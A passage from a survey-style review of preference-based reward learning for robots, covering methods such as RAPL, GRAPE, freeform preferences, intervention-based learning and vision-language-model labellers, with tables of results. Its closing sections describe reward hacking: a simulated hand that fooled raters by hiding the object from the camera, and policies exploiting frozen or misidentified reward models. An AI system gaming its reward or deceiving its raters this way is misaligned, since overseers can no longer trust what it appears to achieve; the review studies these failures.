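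An ordinary reward model that works from camera images has to learn two things from the same few answers: which parts of the image matter, and how good they make the behaviour. Tian and colleagues spend all the answers on the first. In their method, representation-aligned preference learning (RAPL), the user ranks three videos of the robot. If the order is A, B, C, training adjusts a pretrained image network so that B ends up closer to A than C does. The probability of that answer is

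$$P=\frac{e^{-d(A,B)}}{e^{-d(A,B)}+e^{-d(A,C)}},$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula with negative distances in place of summed rewards. The distance $d$ is the lowest total cost of matching the frames of one video to the frames of the other, as the network represents them. After training, the program can score a new video by how closely it matches a preferred one.

For each task, the user gave 20 rankings, and Tian and colleagues used the resulting reward to generate 200 synthetic ones. They fine-tuned the policy on these with direct preference optimisation, which needs no simulator or further trial and error, and then tested each policy on 15 arrangements of the objects. The scores measure how often the user approved of the result.

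| Task | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary reward model, 20 rankings | Ordinary reward model, 60 rankings | RAPL, 20 rankings | 100 rankings by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Chips | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Tian and colleagues conclude that RAPL performs comparably to labelling by hand and takes a fifth of the human effort. That holds for the cup and the chips but not clearly for the fork, where the robot still displeased the user about half the time. With 15 tests, a difference of 0.1 is one or two attempts. The policy trained on hand-made rankings also learned from only half as many rankings as the policy trained on synthetic ones.

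The fork task is the best evidence that the user's answers mattered. The same matching method, with an image network trained on demonstrations but not on the user's answers, scored 0.6 on the chips task but 0.1 on the fork task. More answers would probably have helped. In a simulated task of pushing objects together, RAPL's success rate rose from about 45% with 25 rankings to 70% with 150.

### Preference losses for vision-language-action models

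Direct preference optimisation has also spread to vision-language-action models, large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, adapt the loss to whole attempts at a task. They begin with a policy $\pi$ that should earn a high reward without moving far from the base policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For the best such policy, the reward of an attempt $\zeta$ equals

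$$r(\zeta)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(\zeta)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\zeta)}+\text{constant},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the policy to its starting point. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss for a preferred attempt $\zeta_w$ and a rejected attempt $\zeta_l$ that start from the same situation:

$$L=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(\zeta_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\zeta_w)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(\zeta_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\zeta_l)}\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

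The constants cancel, and the logarithm of an attempt's probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its steps. If training raises this sum by 5 for the preferred attempt and lowers it by 5 for the rejected one, the predicted probability of the preference rises from 0.5 to 0.731 with $\beta=0.1$. The loss resembles that of contrastive preference learning, except that it compares every probability with the base policy's.

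Zhang and colleagues applied it to OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion weights, and tested it on a physical robot in 300 attempts covering 30 tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Familiar tasks | All 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Octo, fine-tuned on demonstrations | 20 | 5.7 |
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on demonstrations | 45 | 32.3 |
| OpenVLA, preferences over single steps | 50 | 39.3 |
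| GRAPE, preferences over whole attempts | 67.5 | 50.3 |

GRAPE's lead over plain fine-tuning may come partly from extra experience, because it also learned from the robot's own successes and failures. The comparison with single-step preferences is more informative about the loss. But judging whole attempts, like judging whole clips, counts a bad grasp against the good reach before it.

GRAPE's preferences came from a program rather than human raters. The program ranked attempts by whether they succeeded, the probability the policy assigned to them, and cost functions written by a language model. The results therefore support this way of training a robot from preferences, whatever their source. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes a version with human help that optimises preferences over actions.

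### Grading a peeled apple

Some tasks need a finer measure than success or failure. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Peel with a Knife*, taught a Kinova Gen3 arm to peel cucumbers, apples and potatoes with a knife. Even when the robot removes the skin, the strip of peel can be too thick, uneven or broken. The policy receives observations from a force sensor and two cameras on the wrist, and sends a target ten times a second. A conventional controller adjusts the arm 500 times a second to follow that target.

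The robot first learned to imitate 50 to 200 strokes that an operator had performed by remote control. One expert then rated the strokes instead of comparing them, putting each half-second into one of six thickness categories and giving each whole stroke a score from 0 to 9. The average cucumber stroke lasts 46 seconds and needs about 92 thickness labels, so even a small number of demonstrations can require many judgements.

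A reward model learned to predict a weighted sum of the two ratings. On recordings held back from training, it put more than 90% of pairs in the same order as the expert. Lin and colleagues then froze the imitation policy and trained a small second network that adds a correction $a^{\text{res}}_t$ to each action. Its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[w_t\big\lVert a^{\text{res}}_t-(a_t-a^{\text{base}}_t)\big\rVert^2\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert a^{\text{res}}_t\rVert^2\Big],\qquad w_t\propto e^{\beta r_t}.$$

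Here $a_t$ is the operator's action, $a^{\text{base}}_t$ is the frozen policy's action and $r_t$ is the reward. The first term moves the robot's actions towards the operator's highest-rated ones, and the second keeps the corrections small. Training uses only recordings, so the robot doesn't have to learn by trial and error while holding a knife.

The table shows how many of five test runs succeeded, with the average score in brackets. A run counted as successful if its score exceeded 3.

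| Version | Apple | Potato |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3 (3.8) | 4 (5.9) |
| Fine-tuned on thickness ratings | 2 (3.8) | 3 (4.0) |
| Fine-tuned on overall scores | 0 (1.4) | 3 (4.4) |
| Fine-tuned on both | 5 (7.1) | 5 (7.3) |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 40%" is the increase from three successfully peeled apples out of five to all five. Lin and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals of 23% to 88% for three successes in five and 57% to 100% for five in five, so the difference could be due to chance. The rise in average scores is more convincing, at least for apples. Fine-tuning on only one kind of rating did not improve on imitation for either food. When the whole policy was fine-tuned without the separate correction network, it peeled no apples and two potatoes, so training on feedback can evidently make a competent policy worse if the method is poor.

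The expert's rubric also defines a good peel in both training and testing. Lin and colleagues present this as fitting a robot to one fixed standard and leave disagreement between raters to later work.

### Letting raters name what matters

The researchers in the peeling study chose its two quality scales themselves, whereas *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lets raters choose the scales. Suppose a robot has to put toast on a plate. In one video it uses a spatula but drops the toast, and in the other it places the toast well but holds it in its gripper. To pick the better video, a rater must decide how to weigh hygiene against success, and may decide differently next time. In freeform preference learning (FPL), the rater can write "hygiene" and "quality of plating" and compare the videos on each one separately.

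The reward model is a vision-language model that receives the video and the name of a criterion. Its loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, added up over the criteria:

$$L=-\sum_k\ln\sigma\big(r(\tau_w^k\mid l_k)-r(\tau_l^k\mid l_k)\big),$$

where $l_k$ is the wording of criterion $k$, and $\tau_w^k$ and $\tau_l^k$ are the attempts that the rater preferred and rejected on it. Because the wording is an input, the model can treat "speed" and "fast" as related without anyone merging them by hand.

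Torne and colleagues write the scores into the instruction of a vision-language-action model, Physical Intelligence's $\pi_{0.5}$, rather than combining them into a single reward. They train the model to reproduce each recorded attempt given that attempt's scores. A clumsy attempt might have scores of −0.8 for smoothness and −2.1 for hygiene. At test time, the user requests high scores. Bad attempts are still useful because the model learns from them which movements go with low scores.

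#### Results with a Franka arm

Torne and colleagues tested four tasks, with about 20 attempts per method. For the toast task, raters compared 295 pairs of videos and gave 1,477 answers under 41 labels. The researchers reduced these labels to five criteria for the policy. The other tasks used 239 to 325 pairs each. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Imitation, including successful attempts by the robot | One overall preference | FPL |
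|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 65 | 77 | 94 |
| Plate toast | 30 | 10 | 70 |
| Fold shorts | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 29 | 19 | 81 |

On every task except the shorts, the version with one overall preference received about as many answers as FPL, so FPL's advantage on those tasks did not come from more labels. Matching FPL's number of answers for the shorts would have cost too much, so the overall-preference version received 1,336 answers, while FPL's raters compared 239 pairs on up to ten criteria each. A rater who has watched two videos can judge them on several criteria, and each FPL answer took a little over half as long as an overall preference.

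FPL's average lead of 38 percentage points over the next-best method is somewhat inflated. The cube task has three bowls, and only FPL could be told which one to use, so the other methods scored about as well as guessing. Without that task, FPL still averages 73%, compared with 40% for imitation.

Raters' freedom to name criteria played a smaller part than the paper's title suggests, because they wrote their own only for the toast task. The researchers fixed the list in advance for the other three tasks. Torne and colleagues report that raters of the folded shorts first considered whether the robot had made a fold, then later considered wrinkles and alignment. They attribute this shift to raters writing their own criteria, but their appendix lists the criteria for the shorts as predefined, so the shift may only show which listed criteria raters used.

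Separate scores allowed new combinations of behaviour. In a simulated task, the recordings showed a robot putting a nut on the left peg both quickly and slowly, but on the right peg only slowly. When asked to put the nut on the right peg quickly, FPL took 253 time steps on average, compared with 392 for the better of two versions trained on overall preferences. On a second simulated task, rearranging two objects, FPL's success rate was only slightly higher, at 84% compared with 79% for training on overall preferences.

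Physical Intelligence has used a simpler signal for its own robots. According to Torne and colleagues, the company's $\pi^*_{0.6}$ model (2025) learned from whether attempts succeeded and how long they took. A network predicted how well an attempt was going, and the policy received a label indicating whether an action had improved the prediction. This method requires judging whether each attempt succeeded, but no comparisons. Torne and colleagues built a version that succeeded in 17% of attempts at rearranging the objects, but it used small networks trained from scratch, so its success rate is weak evidence of how well the method works on the company's robots.

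### Taking over the controls

All the feedback described so far came after the robot had finished moving. An operator can also intervene during the movement. When the arm seems about to make a mistake, they take over with a hand-held controller, steer it back and return control to the robot. Luo, Xu and co-workers built HIL-SERL (2025) around such interventions. It stores the operator's actions with the robot's own experience and trains an off-policy algorithm on both, with many updates for each step the robot takes. The task reward records only success or failure.

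Mo and colleagues argue that this wastes information, because an intervention reveals which action the operator rejected as well as which one they chose. Their method, OHP-RL, stores the two as a preference. Let $a_p$ be the operator's action, $a_w$ the action the policy had proposed at the same moment, and $\tilde a$ the action the policy would take there now. The method adds this term to the policy's ordinary loss:

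$$\beta(s)\,\big(\lVert\tilde a-a_p\rVert-\lVert\tilde a-a_w\rVert\big).$$

Lowering it moves the policy towards the operator's action and away from the rejected one. The factor $\beta(s)$, which the paper calls a gate, controls how strongly this happens in state $s$. In states where the operator intervened, the gate's target is $\sigma\big(Q(s,a_p)-Q(s,\tilde a)\big)$, where $Q$ is the critic's estimate of future reward. If the estimate is 0.8 for the operator's action and 0.3 for the policy's, the target is 0.62. If the two estimates are equal, the target is 0.5. In all other recorded states, training moves the gate towards zero.

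A successful episode earns a total reward of 1, so the two estimates can differ by at most about 1, ignoring soft actor-critic's bonus for random actions. This keeps the gate's target between 0.27 and 0.73, so the operator's old corrections retain considerable influence even after the policy has found something better.

The experiments used a Franka arm with three cameras. The robot had to press a bell from above, push a ball to a goal and move a bag of sand. Training started with a few successful demonstrations, and an image classifier decided whether each attempt had succeeded. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded without an operator after training.

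| Method | Use of interventions | Bell | Ball | Sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Imitates them, without a task reward | 64 | 26 | 12 |
| HIL-SERL | Learns from them as extra experience | 98 | 36 | 16 |
| SiLRI | Also holds the policy close to an imitation of them | 100 | 46 | 66 |
| OHP-RL | Learns from them as preferences | 100 | 70 | 68 |

Every rate is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 test runs per task. OHP-RL has a clear lead with the ball. With the sandbag, its lead over SiLRI is probably a single attempt, although Mo and colleagues claim it is substantial. OHP-RL also needed the operator less and less often during training.

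The preferences could not replace the task reward. Without ordinary reinforcement learning, success on the bell task fell from 100% to 34%. Fixing the gate at 0.5 in every state gave 76% success. When Mo and colleagues trained the gate towards 0.5 only where the operator had intervened, success returned to 100%, though presses took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. Most of the gate's benefit on this task seems to come from switching the preferences off where nobody has intervened.

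#### What comparisons and interventions convey

A correction gives the robot an action to take in a situation it has actually reached, and it arrives in time to prevent damage. Comparing two attempts that each broke a cup gives the robot no such action and happens after the damage is done. However, a comparison can show that one successful peel is better than another. An operator who steps in only to prevent failures would never express that preference.

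Intervening also takes more human effort than comparing videos. Anyone who can judge the result can compare two videos, at any time and from anywhere, but intervening requires someone who can drive the arm to watch it throughout training, ready to react. If that person does nothing, the robot may be doing well, or it may have made a mistake that isn't obvious yet.

Operators also don't always know the best action. Mo and colleagues tested this with the sandbag by having the operator move the arm only to a safe region, instead of back towards the correct path. SiLRI, which imitates corrections, fell from 66% to 30%. OHP-RL fell less, from 68% to 52%, because it assumes only that a correction is better than the rejected action.

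*BEE* (2026) also estimates which parts of a correction are reliable. It is designed for vision-language-action models on tasks where a millimetre error can undo all earlier progress. One network predicts how a person would correct a proposed action and how much such corrections vary in each direction of movement. Reinforcement learning then improves the policy under a constraint weighted in each direction by the inverse of the predicted variance. If an operator's corrections typically vary by 1 mm sideways but 3 mm in height, the constraint is nine times as strong sideways, so the robot stays close to the operator's sideways alignment but has more freedom to choose a different height.

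## Labels from vision-language models in place of human ones

Every comparison, rating and correction described so far takes a person's time. A vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and outputs text, can replace the human rater in judging which of two results is closer to a goal. Unlike a scripted teacher, it needs only a description of the goal, not a hidden reward.

An earlier approach computed the reward directly from such networks. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses CLIP, a network that turns an image and a sentence into two vectors. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them, which is higher when the image fits the sentence better. With one sentence per task, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", a MuJoCo humanoid learned to kneel, do the splits and sit in the lotus position. In *VLM-RM: Specifying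 Rewards with Natural Language*, larger networks gave more accurate rewards. But these scores are often noisy and depend heavily on the wording of the task, according to *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025).

### RL-VLM-F and pairs of images

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision-language model to compare images instead of scoring them. It keeps PEBBLE's training loop, including relabelling stored experience, and replaces only the rater. Each "clip" is a single image, so the Bradley-Terry formula compares two rewards instead of two sums of rewards. On the Meta-World tasks, the program draws 40 random pairs of stored images every 4,000 steps.

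Labelling a pair takes two prompts:

1. The first shows both images and asks what each contains and whether they differ in how well they achieve the goal. The model answers in free text.
2. The second repeats the questions and the model's answers, then asks for a single number: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, and −1 if the text is unsure or finds no difference.

The program discards every pair labelled −1, so the reward model learns nothing from ties, unlike in the 2017 work. When Wang and colleagues asked the vision-language model for the label in one step, without the written analysis, performance fell on three of the four tasks they tried.

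Only the goal in the wording changes between tasks. For one task it is "to open the drawer", but for sweeping a cube into a hole it is to minimise the distance between the cube and the hole. The instructions already contain part of the reward, as the contractors' rules did in 2017.

Three image networks learn the reward from the labels, while the policy receives the usual numerical observations. To make the scenes easier to judge, Wang and colleagues also moved the camera to show the target clearly, started the gripper near it, and made the Meta-World robot transparent so that the model would focus on the object. Labels from these images can't reflect any preference about how the arm moves.

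#### Tasks, scores and accuracy

The seven tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, three Meta-World tasks (opening a drawer, pushing a football into a goal and sweeping a cube), and three tasks with cloth, rope or water. Gemini Pro did poorly at labelling cloth folding, so GPT-4V labelled that task and Gemini Pro labelled the other six. The limit was 500 labels for the cloth task, 10,000 to 12,000 for the pole, rope and water tasks, and 20,000 for each Meta-World task. At the pace of the 2017 raters, a person would take 17 to 28 hours to give 20,000 labels.

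On all seven tasks, averaged over five runs, RL-VLM-F beat the CLIP reward and the other methods that used only images and a task description. The CLIP reward solved only the pole task. In Wang and colleagues' learning curves, RL-VLM-F matched or exceeded training on perfect scripted comparisons on every task except the cloth one. It did better than the scripted comparisons on sweeping, perhaps because the benchmark's reward also gives credit for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

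On every task, asking the same models to score each image from 0 to 1 worked worse than asking them to compare two images. For the drawer, most scores were probably 0, and the reward model learned to predict 0 everywhere. A model comparing two images can still rank them when the drawer is nearly shut in both.

Wang and colleagues checked the labels against the true reward. Correct answers outnumbered wrong ones on every task, and the share of correct answers generally rose with the difference in progress between the two images. The errors therefore fall mostly on close pairs, as they do with B-Pref's random teacher, and the large number of labels may have helped to outweigh them.

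### LAPP, MAPL and what a still image leaves out

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *MAPL* that this approach suits walking robots badly. A robot in mid-stride looks much the same at 0.5 metres per second as at 1, so labels from single images can hardly teach it to hold an exact speed. Walking also has several goals, and a single overall answer forces the model to weigh speed against stability in some unstated way.

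In *LAPP*, Jian and colleagues (2025) had already replaced images with numerical records of the robot's states and actions. A language model compares these records, and its labels train a preference predictor that guides the policy during reinforcement learning. Jian and colleagues report that four-legged robots learned backflips this way, which they say standard rewards written by hand or by a language model could not achieve. But LAPP adds its learned reward to a carefully engineered one, as Chen and colleagues point out, so the backflips don't show that the labels are enough on their own. When they ran LAPP without the engineered reward, it failed to learn useful policies.

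MAPL also uses numbers, but with a separate question for each objective. GPT-5-mini reads six evenly spaced moments from each clip and answers each question several times, and the program takes the majority answer. The table shows how often the answers agreed with the matching part of an expert's reward on 100 pairs.

| Objective | What the model reads | One prompt for all objectives | Separate prompts (MAPL) |
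|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | Actual and commanded velocity, foot contacts | 67% | 88% |
| Stability | Body height, vertical speed, rocking | 67% | 76% |
| Smoothness | Changes in the motor commands, stumbles | 98% | 98% |

A single overall answer agreed with the complete expert reward on 63% of pairs, and LAPP's prompt reached 68%.

A transformer with one output per objective learns from these labels. Its weighted total $s_t$ scores the state at step $t$, and the policy's reward is the change in that score, $r_t=s_t-s_{t-1}$. For an endless episode, the return is then

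$$\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}(s_t-s_{t-1})=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}s_t-s_0.$$

The policy can't affect the starting score $s_0$, so this reward ranks policies just as $s_t$ would. Comparisons determine scores only up to an added constant, which subtracting $s_0$ removes. But performance fell substantially when Chen and colleagues used $s_t$ alone as the reward, so the subtraction must either make learning easier or matter because some episodes end early.

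MAPL was tested on a simulated Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot, on flat ground, waves, stairs and obstacles. With 500 labelled pairs and five runs per terrain, it matched or beat the expert's ten-term reward. It also followed commanded speeds between 0.4 and 1.0 metres per second more closely than the other methods. Reward code that a language model wrote from the same prompts did worse. In a separate test on flat ground, using all three objectives scored nearly twice as high as using the best two.

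Chen and colleagues overstate the result when they say that this eliminates task-specific reward engineering. Their prompts set the body height at 0.34 metres, count straight-line speed three times as much as turning, and encourage a trot. The researchers also chose the weights of the three objectives by hand, giving smoothness more weight on stairs and obstacles. One rule, presumably by mistake, tells the model to slightly prefer very small speed errors to perfect tracking. The simulator supplies all the measurements, so GPT-5-mini does much the same job as a scripted teacher, with the rules in English instead of code. Ranking the clips with a short program that applied the same rules would have shown what the language model contributes.

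### Progress along a demonstration

Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, derive labels from demonstrations without asking a model any questions. A pretrained image network measures how closely the robot's view at step $t$ matches frame $j$ of a demonstration, as a number $P_{t,j}$ between 0 and 1. The program then computes how well the robot has covered the frames up to $j$, in order:

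$$C_{t,j}=\max\{C_{t-1,j},\;C_{t,j-1}P_{t,j}\}.$$

A frame counts as covered only if the robot has also covered the ones before it. For a demonstration of $n$ frames, progress at step $t$ is $p_t=C_{t,n-1}P_{t,n}$.

A clip's score is its progress at the end minus its progress just before the start. If one clip goes from 0.2 to 0.6 and another from 0.85 to 0.90, the first scores 0.40 and the second 0.05, so the first is preferred. Adding up the progress values would have favoured the second only because it began later in the task. The program takes each clip's best score over 10 to 40 demonstrations, so that a robot can follow any of several valid strategies, and discards pairs whose scores are close. Because the clips are equally long, the labels favour faster progress, not a particular speed.

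Luu and colleagues used the labels to fine-tune a base policy with a loss much like GRAPE's. They started from policies that succeeded about 40% of the time on five simulated arm tasks, and gave each policy 500 of its own attempts and about 80 to 120 demonstrations. The table gives the success rate, in percent over three runs, for each source of labels under the same procedure. S3D is a video network that, like CLIP, scores similarity to a description, and Robometer is a pretrained model of task progress.

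| Source of labels | Lift a cube | Move a can | Place a nut | Transport a hammer | Hang a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 36.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 | 21.3 | 30.7 |
| S3D | 53.3 | 60.0 | 62.8 | 26.7 | 54.0 |
| Robometer | 38.7 | 85.3 | 40.0 | 28.0 | 31.3 |
| Progress along demonstrations | 96.7 | 89.3 | 72.0 | 58.7 | 56.0 |

The cube policy succeeded in 44.0% of attempts before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning with labels from CLIP and Robometer made it worse. The comparison leaves out large models that answer questions about pairs, such as those in RL-VLM-F, so it doesn't show that demonstrations are a better source than such answers.

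Luu and colleagues also fine-tuned GR00T N1.7, a vision-language-action model with 3 billion parameters, on ten simulated household tasks. With five demonstrations and 20 attempts per task, average success rose from 50.5% to 72.1%. Imitating the demonstrations and the successful attempts raised it to 64.8%, but required the simulator to identify the successes. Neither method produced a policy that could put two moka pots on a stove, a task the base policy had failed in all 20 attempts.

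These labels only roughly reflect the preferences of whoever gave the demonstrations. In the five arm tasks, the program uses the shortest demonstrations as its references, so a careful, slow operator has less influence than a quick one. Luu and colleagues also expect trouble with tasks where the robot must undo some of its progress before finishing.

### Agreement with people

Wang, Chen, Luu and their colleagues checked their labels against a benchmark's reward, not people's answers. The two can differ a good deal, as human and scripted labels did for Kim and colleagues. GPT-5-mini's 88% agreement on velocity is therefore weak evidence of whether a particular owner would like how the robot walks.

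The closest comparison with people comes from Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, a method for choosing pairs that a rater can tell apart, instead of the uncertain pairs that PEBBLE favours. DAPPER trains a new policy from scratch after each update of the reward model and pairs its behaviour with that of an older policy. A second network $D$ learns from past "can't decide" answers to predict which pairs a rater can judge. The policy's reward is

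$$r=(1-\beta)R^H+\beta R^D,\qquad \beta=0.6,$$

where $R^H$ is the learned preference reward and $R^D$ is the average prediction of $D$ for comparisons with older policies. In most of the experiments, a program played the rater. DAPPER then needed about a tenth as many questions as earlier methods, though still hundreds, to teach a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot, a target posture.

Kadokawa and colleagues also showed five people 105 pairs of videos and asked which robot's body height and tilt were closer to a reference video. They measured each robot's distance from the target as

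$$d=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(\frac{|\text{height error}|}{40\text{ cm}}+\frac{|\text{tilt error}|}{20^\circ}\right).$$

When the two distances were nearly equal, people chose "can't decide" about 60% of the time. Everyone could decide once the distances differed by more than 0.4, roughly the gap between a perfect posture and one that is 16 cm too low and tilted by 4 degrees. When people decided, they were right more than 80% of the time even on the closest pairs, and always right when the difference exceeded 0.3.

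In a separate test, GPT-5 judged the same two qualities from three frames per video. Vision-language models rarely choose "can't decide" on their own, so the prompt told GPT-5 to estimate height and tilt in each frame and apply a statistical test to the estimates. On pairs from a single policy, it was right 61.9% of the time and left 46.9% of pairs undecided. On DAPPER's pairs, it was right 84.7% of the time and left 23.6% undecided. The policy trained on DAPPER's pairs ended at a distance of 0.005 from the target posture, compared with 0.318 for the policy trained on single-policy pairs.

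The people and GPT-5 judged different pairs, so their accuracies aren't directly comparable. Still, GPT-5's 61.9% is well below what people achieved on the hardest pairs they were willing to answer, which suggests that GPT-5 was the weaker judge. Kadokawa and colleagues call their test preliminary and name weak spatial understanding and overconfidence as the main limitations. GPT-5 also saved only a modest amount of human time, since people took about 7 seconds per answer and the 1,000 questions allowed in each run would have taken one person about two hours.

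That test had a correct answer because everyone was given the same reference posture. There is no such reference for a user's own taste, which may be hard to describe in a prompt. *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (2025) uses a language model to turn an instruction into several candidate gaits, then has the user rank them, because people without training can't easily put differences between gaits into words. The fork task of Tian and colleagues raises the same difficulty. Given only the instruction to put the fork in the bowl, a model has no basis for preferring a robot that holds it by the handle, and the user may not think to mention the handle until they have watched the robot grab the tines.

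## How learned rewards fail in physical tasks

A policy trained on human judgements can go wrong because the raters misjudged the behaviour, or because the reward model learned the wrong rule from correct judgements. The first problem occurred in 2017, when OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. Raters compared short videos of its attempts, and the policy learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, which looked to them like a grasp. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which learning algorithms surprised their designers, attributes the failure to the single camera viewpoint.

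The training loop worked as designed, producing more of the behaviour that raters preferred. More answers based on the same camera view would only have reinforced the mistake. Assuming that 10% of answers are random doesn't help either, because this accounts for occasional slips but not for an illusion that misleads every rater in the same way.

OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth. It says this solved the problem but gives no success rates. The lines wouldn't show raters when a hand touches the object but grips it too weakly to lift it.

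### Reward models that stop receiving labels

Correct labels can also produce a bad reward if they are all collected at the start of training. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that this hurt the simulated robots' performance and could lead to bizarre behaviour. In the Atari game Pong, for example, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on indefinitely.

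Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, froze reward models from successful training runs on nine games and used them to train new policies from scratch. In three games, the new policies did much worse than policies trained alongside a reward model that was still receiving labels. The predicted reward kept rising while the game score plummeted, because the new policies had found loopholes in the reward models.

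New labels help because an exploited error soon appears in the clips that raters compare. Suppose the learned reward scores a loophole clip 5 points higher in total than an ordinary clip, but the rater prefers the ordinary one. Under the plain Bradley-Terry formula, the slope of the loss is 0.993, about 150 times the 0.007 it would be if the rater had agreed with the prediction. Assuming that 10% of answers are random reduces the slope to about 0.11, because a very surprising answer is then probably a mistake. Closing the loophole may therefore take several such answers.

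Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation of the reward model only when it was frozen. During online training, scores sometimes dropped temporarily, especially when labels were noisy. New human labels could also produce rewards that trapped the policy in repetitive, fruitless behaviour, because annotators favoured clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in a particular direction.

### Accurate predictions and bad policies

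In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied errors in the reward model using MuJoCo's Reacher and two simulated care tasks, in which a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on the person's arm. A program labelled pairs of whole episodes using the true reward, so the main experiment had no rater error.

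The episodes came from an expert policy that took random actions between 0% and 100% of the time. The largest training set had 52,326 comparisons, every possible pair of 324 episodes. Tien and colleagues tested each reward model on 1,770 pairs from 60 other episodes, then used it to train a policy for a million steps. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Task | Comparisons predicted correctly | Success, policy trained on learned reward | Success, policy trained on true reward |
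|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the bad policies above the good ones, so the low success rates can't be explained by reinforcement learning failing to optimise a good reward. In Reacher, the policy trained on the learned reward earned 45.0 under that reward, while the policy trained on the true reward earned 3.4.

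The Reacher arm folded up and spun instead of moving to the target. In the training episodes, joint speed correlated slightly with reward, and the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. The arm spun far faster than in the training data, so even this small weight produced a large reward.

A feeding robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In most training episodes, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model had learned to reward movement in that direction rather than closeness to the mouth. Both rules favour the same movement until the spoon reaches the mouth, but after that the learned rule rewards moving past it.

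#### What made the errors better or worse

Eight of the 13 inputs to Reacher's reward model, including joint angles and speeds, had no effect on the true reward. Removing them greatly improved the policy, which did worse the more of them remained. Removing inputs didn't help with the feeding task, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs.

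Missing information hurt performance even more. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and success fell to 4.0%, from 97.3% with full information. The 97.3% is much higher than the 60.3% in the main experiment, so the settings presumably differed.

More data helped substantially only with feeding. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 5.7% to 60.3% in feeding, but only from 4.0% to 10.0% in Reacher and from 0% to 1.3% in itch scratching. Reacher's average true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7, even though prediction accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6%. The data are less varied than the number of comparisons suggests, because each episode appears in hundreds of pairs.

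Tien and colleagues also tested several of B-Pref's faulty teachers. Policies became much worse even though the reward models stayed accurate on test pairs. The teacher that errs mostly on close pairs mislabelled less than 3% of the data, but this still did harm. One reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to a worse policy than another with 98.5%.

Larger reward networks didn't reliably help either. Tien and colleagues compared learned and true rewards using EPIC distance, which ignores differences that can't change the best policy. A larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the reward model's training data (0.210 versus 0.233), but further from it on the situations the trained policy visited (0.707 versus 0.598).

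HalfCheetah was an exception. With 7,140 or more comparisons, the learned reward ranked the good policy about equal to or above the bad one. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the reward model's inputs. Many of the successes with simulated raters come from running tasks like this one, so they may overstate how well preference learning works for tasks such as feeding.

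#### Why accuracy doesn't certify a reward

Test accuracy measures how well a reward model ranks behaviour similar to its training data. Reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour that the model scores highest, which may be unlike anything in the test set. Suppose the true reward is the negative distance to a target, and the learned reward adds 0.02 times the arm's speed. If speeds in the recordings differ by at most 5, the added term shifts a comparison by at most 0.1 per step and rarely changes a ranking. But an arm spinning at a speed of 100 gains 2 per step, which can outweigh the benefit of reaching the target.

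To keep the policy close to the reward model's training data, Tien and colleagues trained a second network to estimate how far the policy had moved from that data, and subtracted a multiple of this estimate from the reward. None of the four penalty sizes they tried helped, and the policy exploited errors in the second network too. REBEL proposes a regulariser to address the same drift, but its experiments covered only walking and running.

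They also tried the remedy that had worked in Atari games, adding comparisons of the policy's latest episodes and updating both the reward model and the policy over 50 rounds. The policy stayed poor even though the reward model's test error stayed very low. They describe this test as preliminary. Ibarz and colleagues had compared clips under two seconds long. Comparing whole episodes instead may have made it harder for the reward model to learn which moments made an episode worse.

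### Opening the wrong drawer

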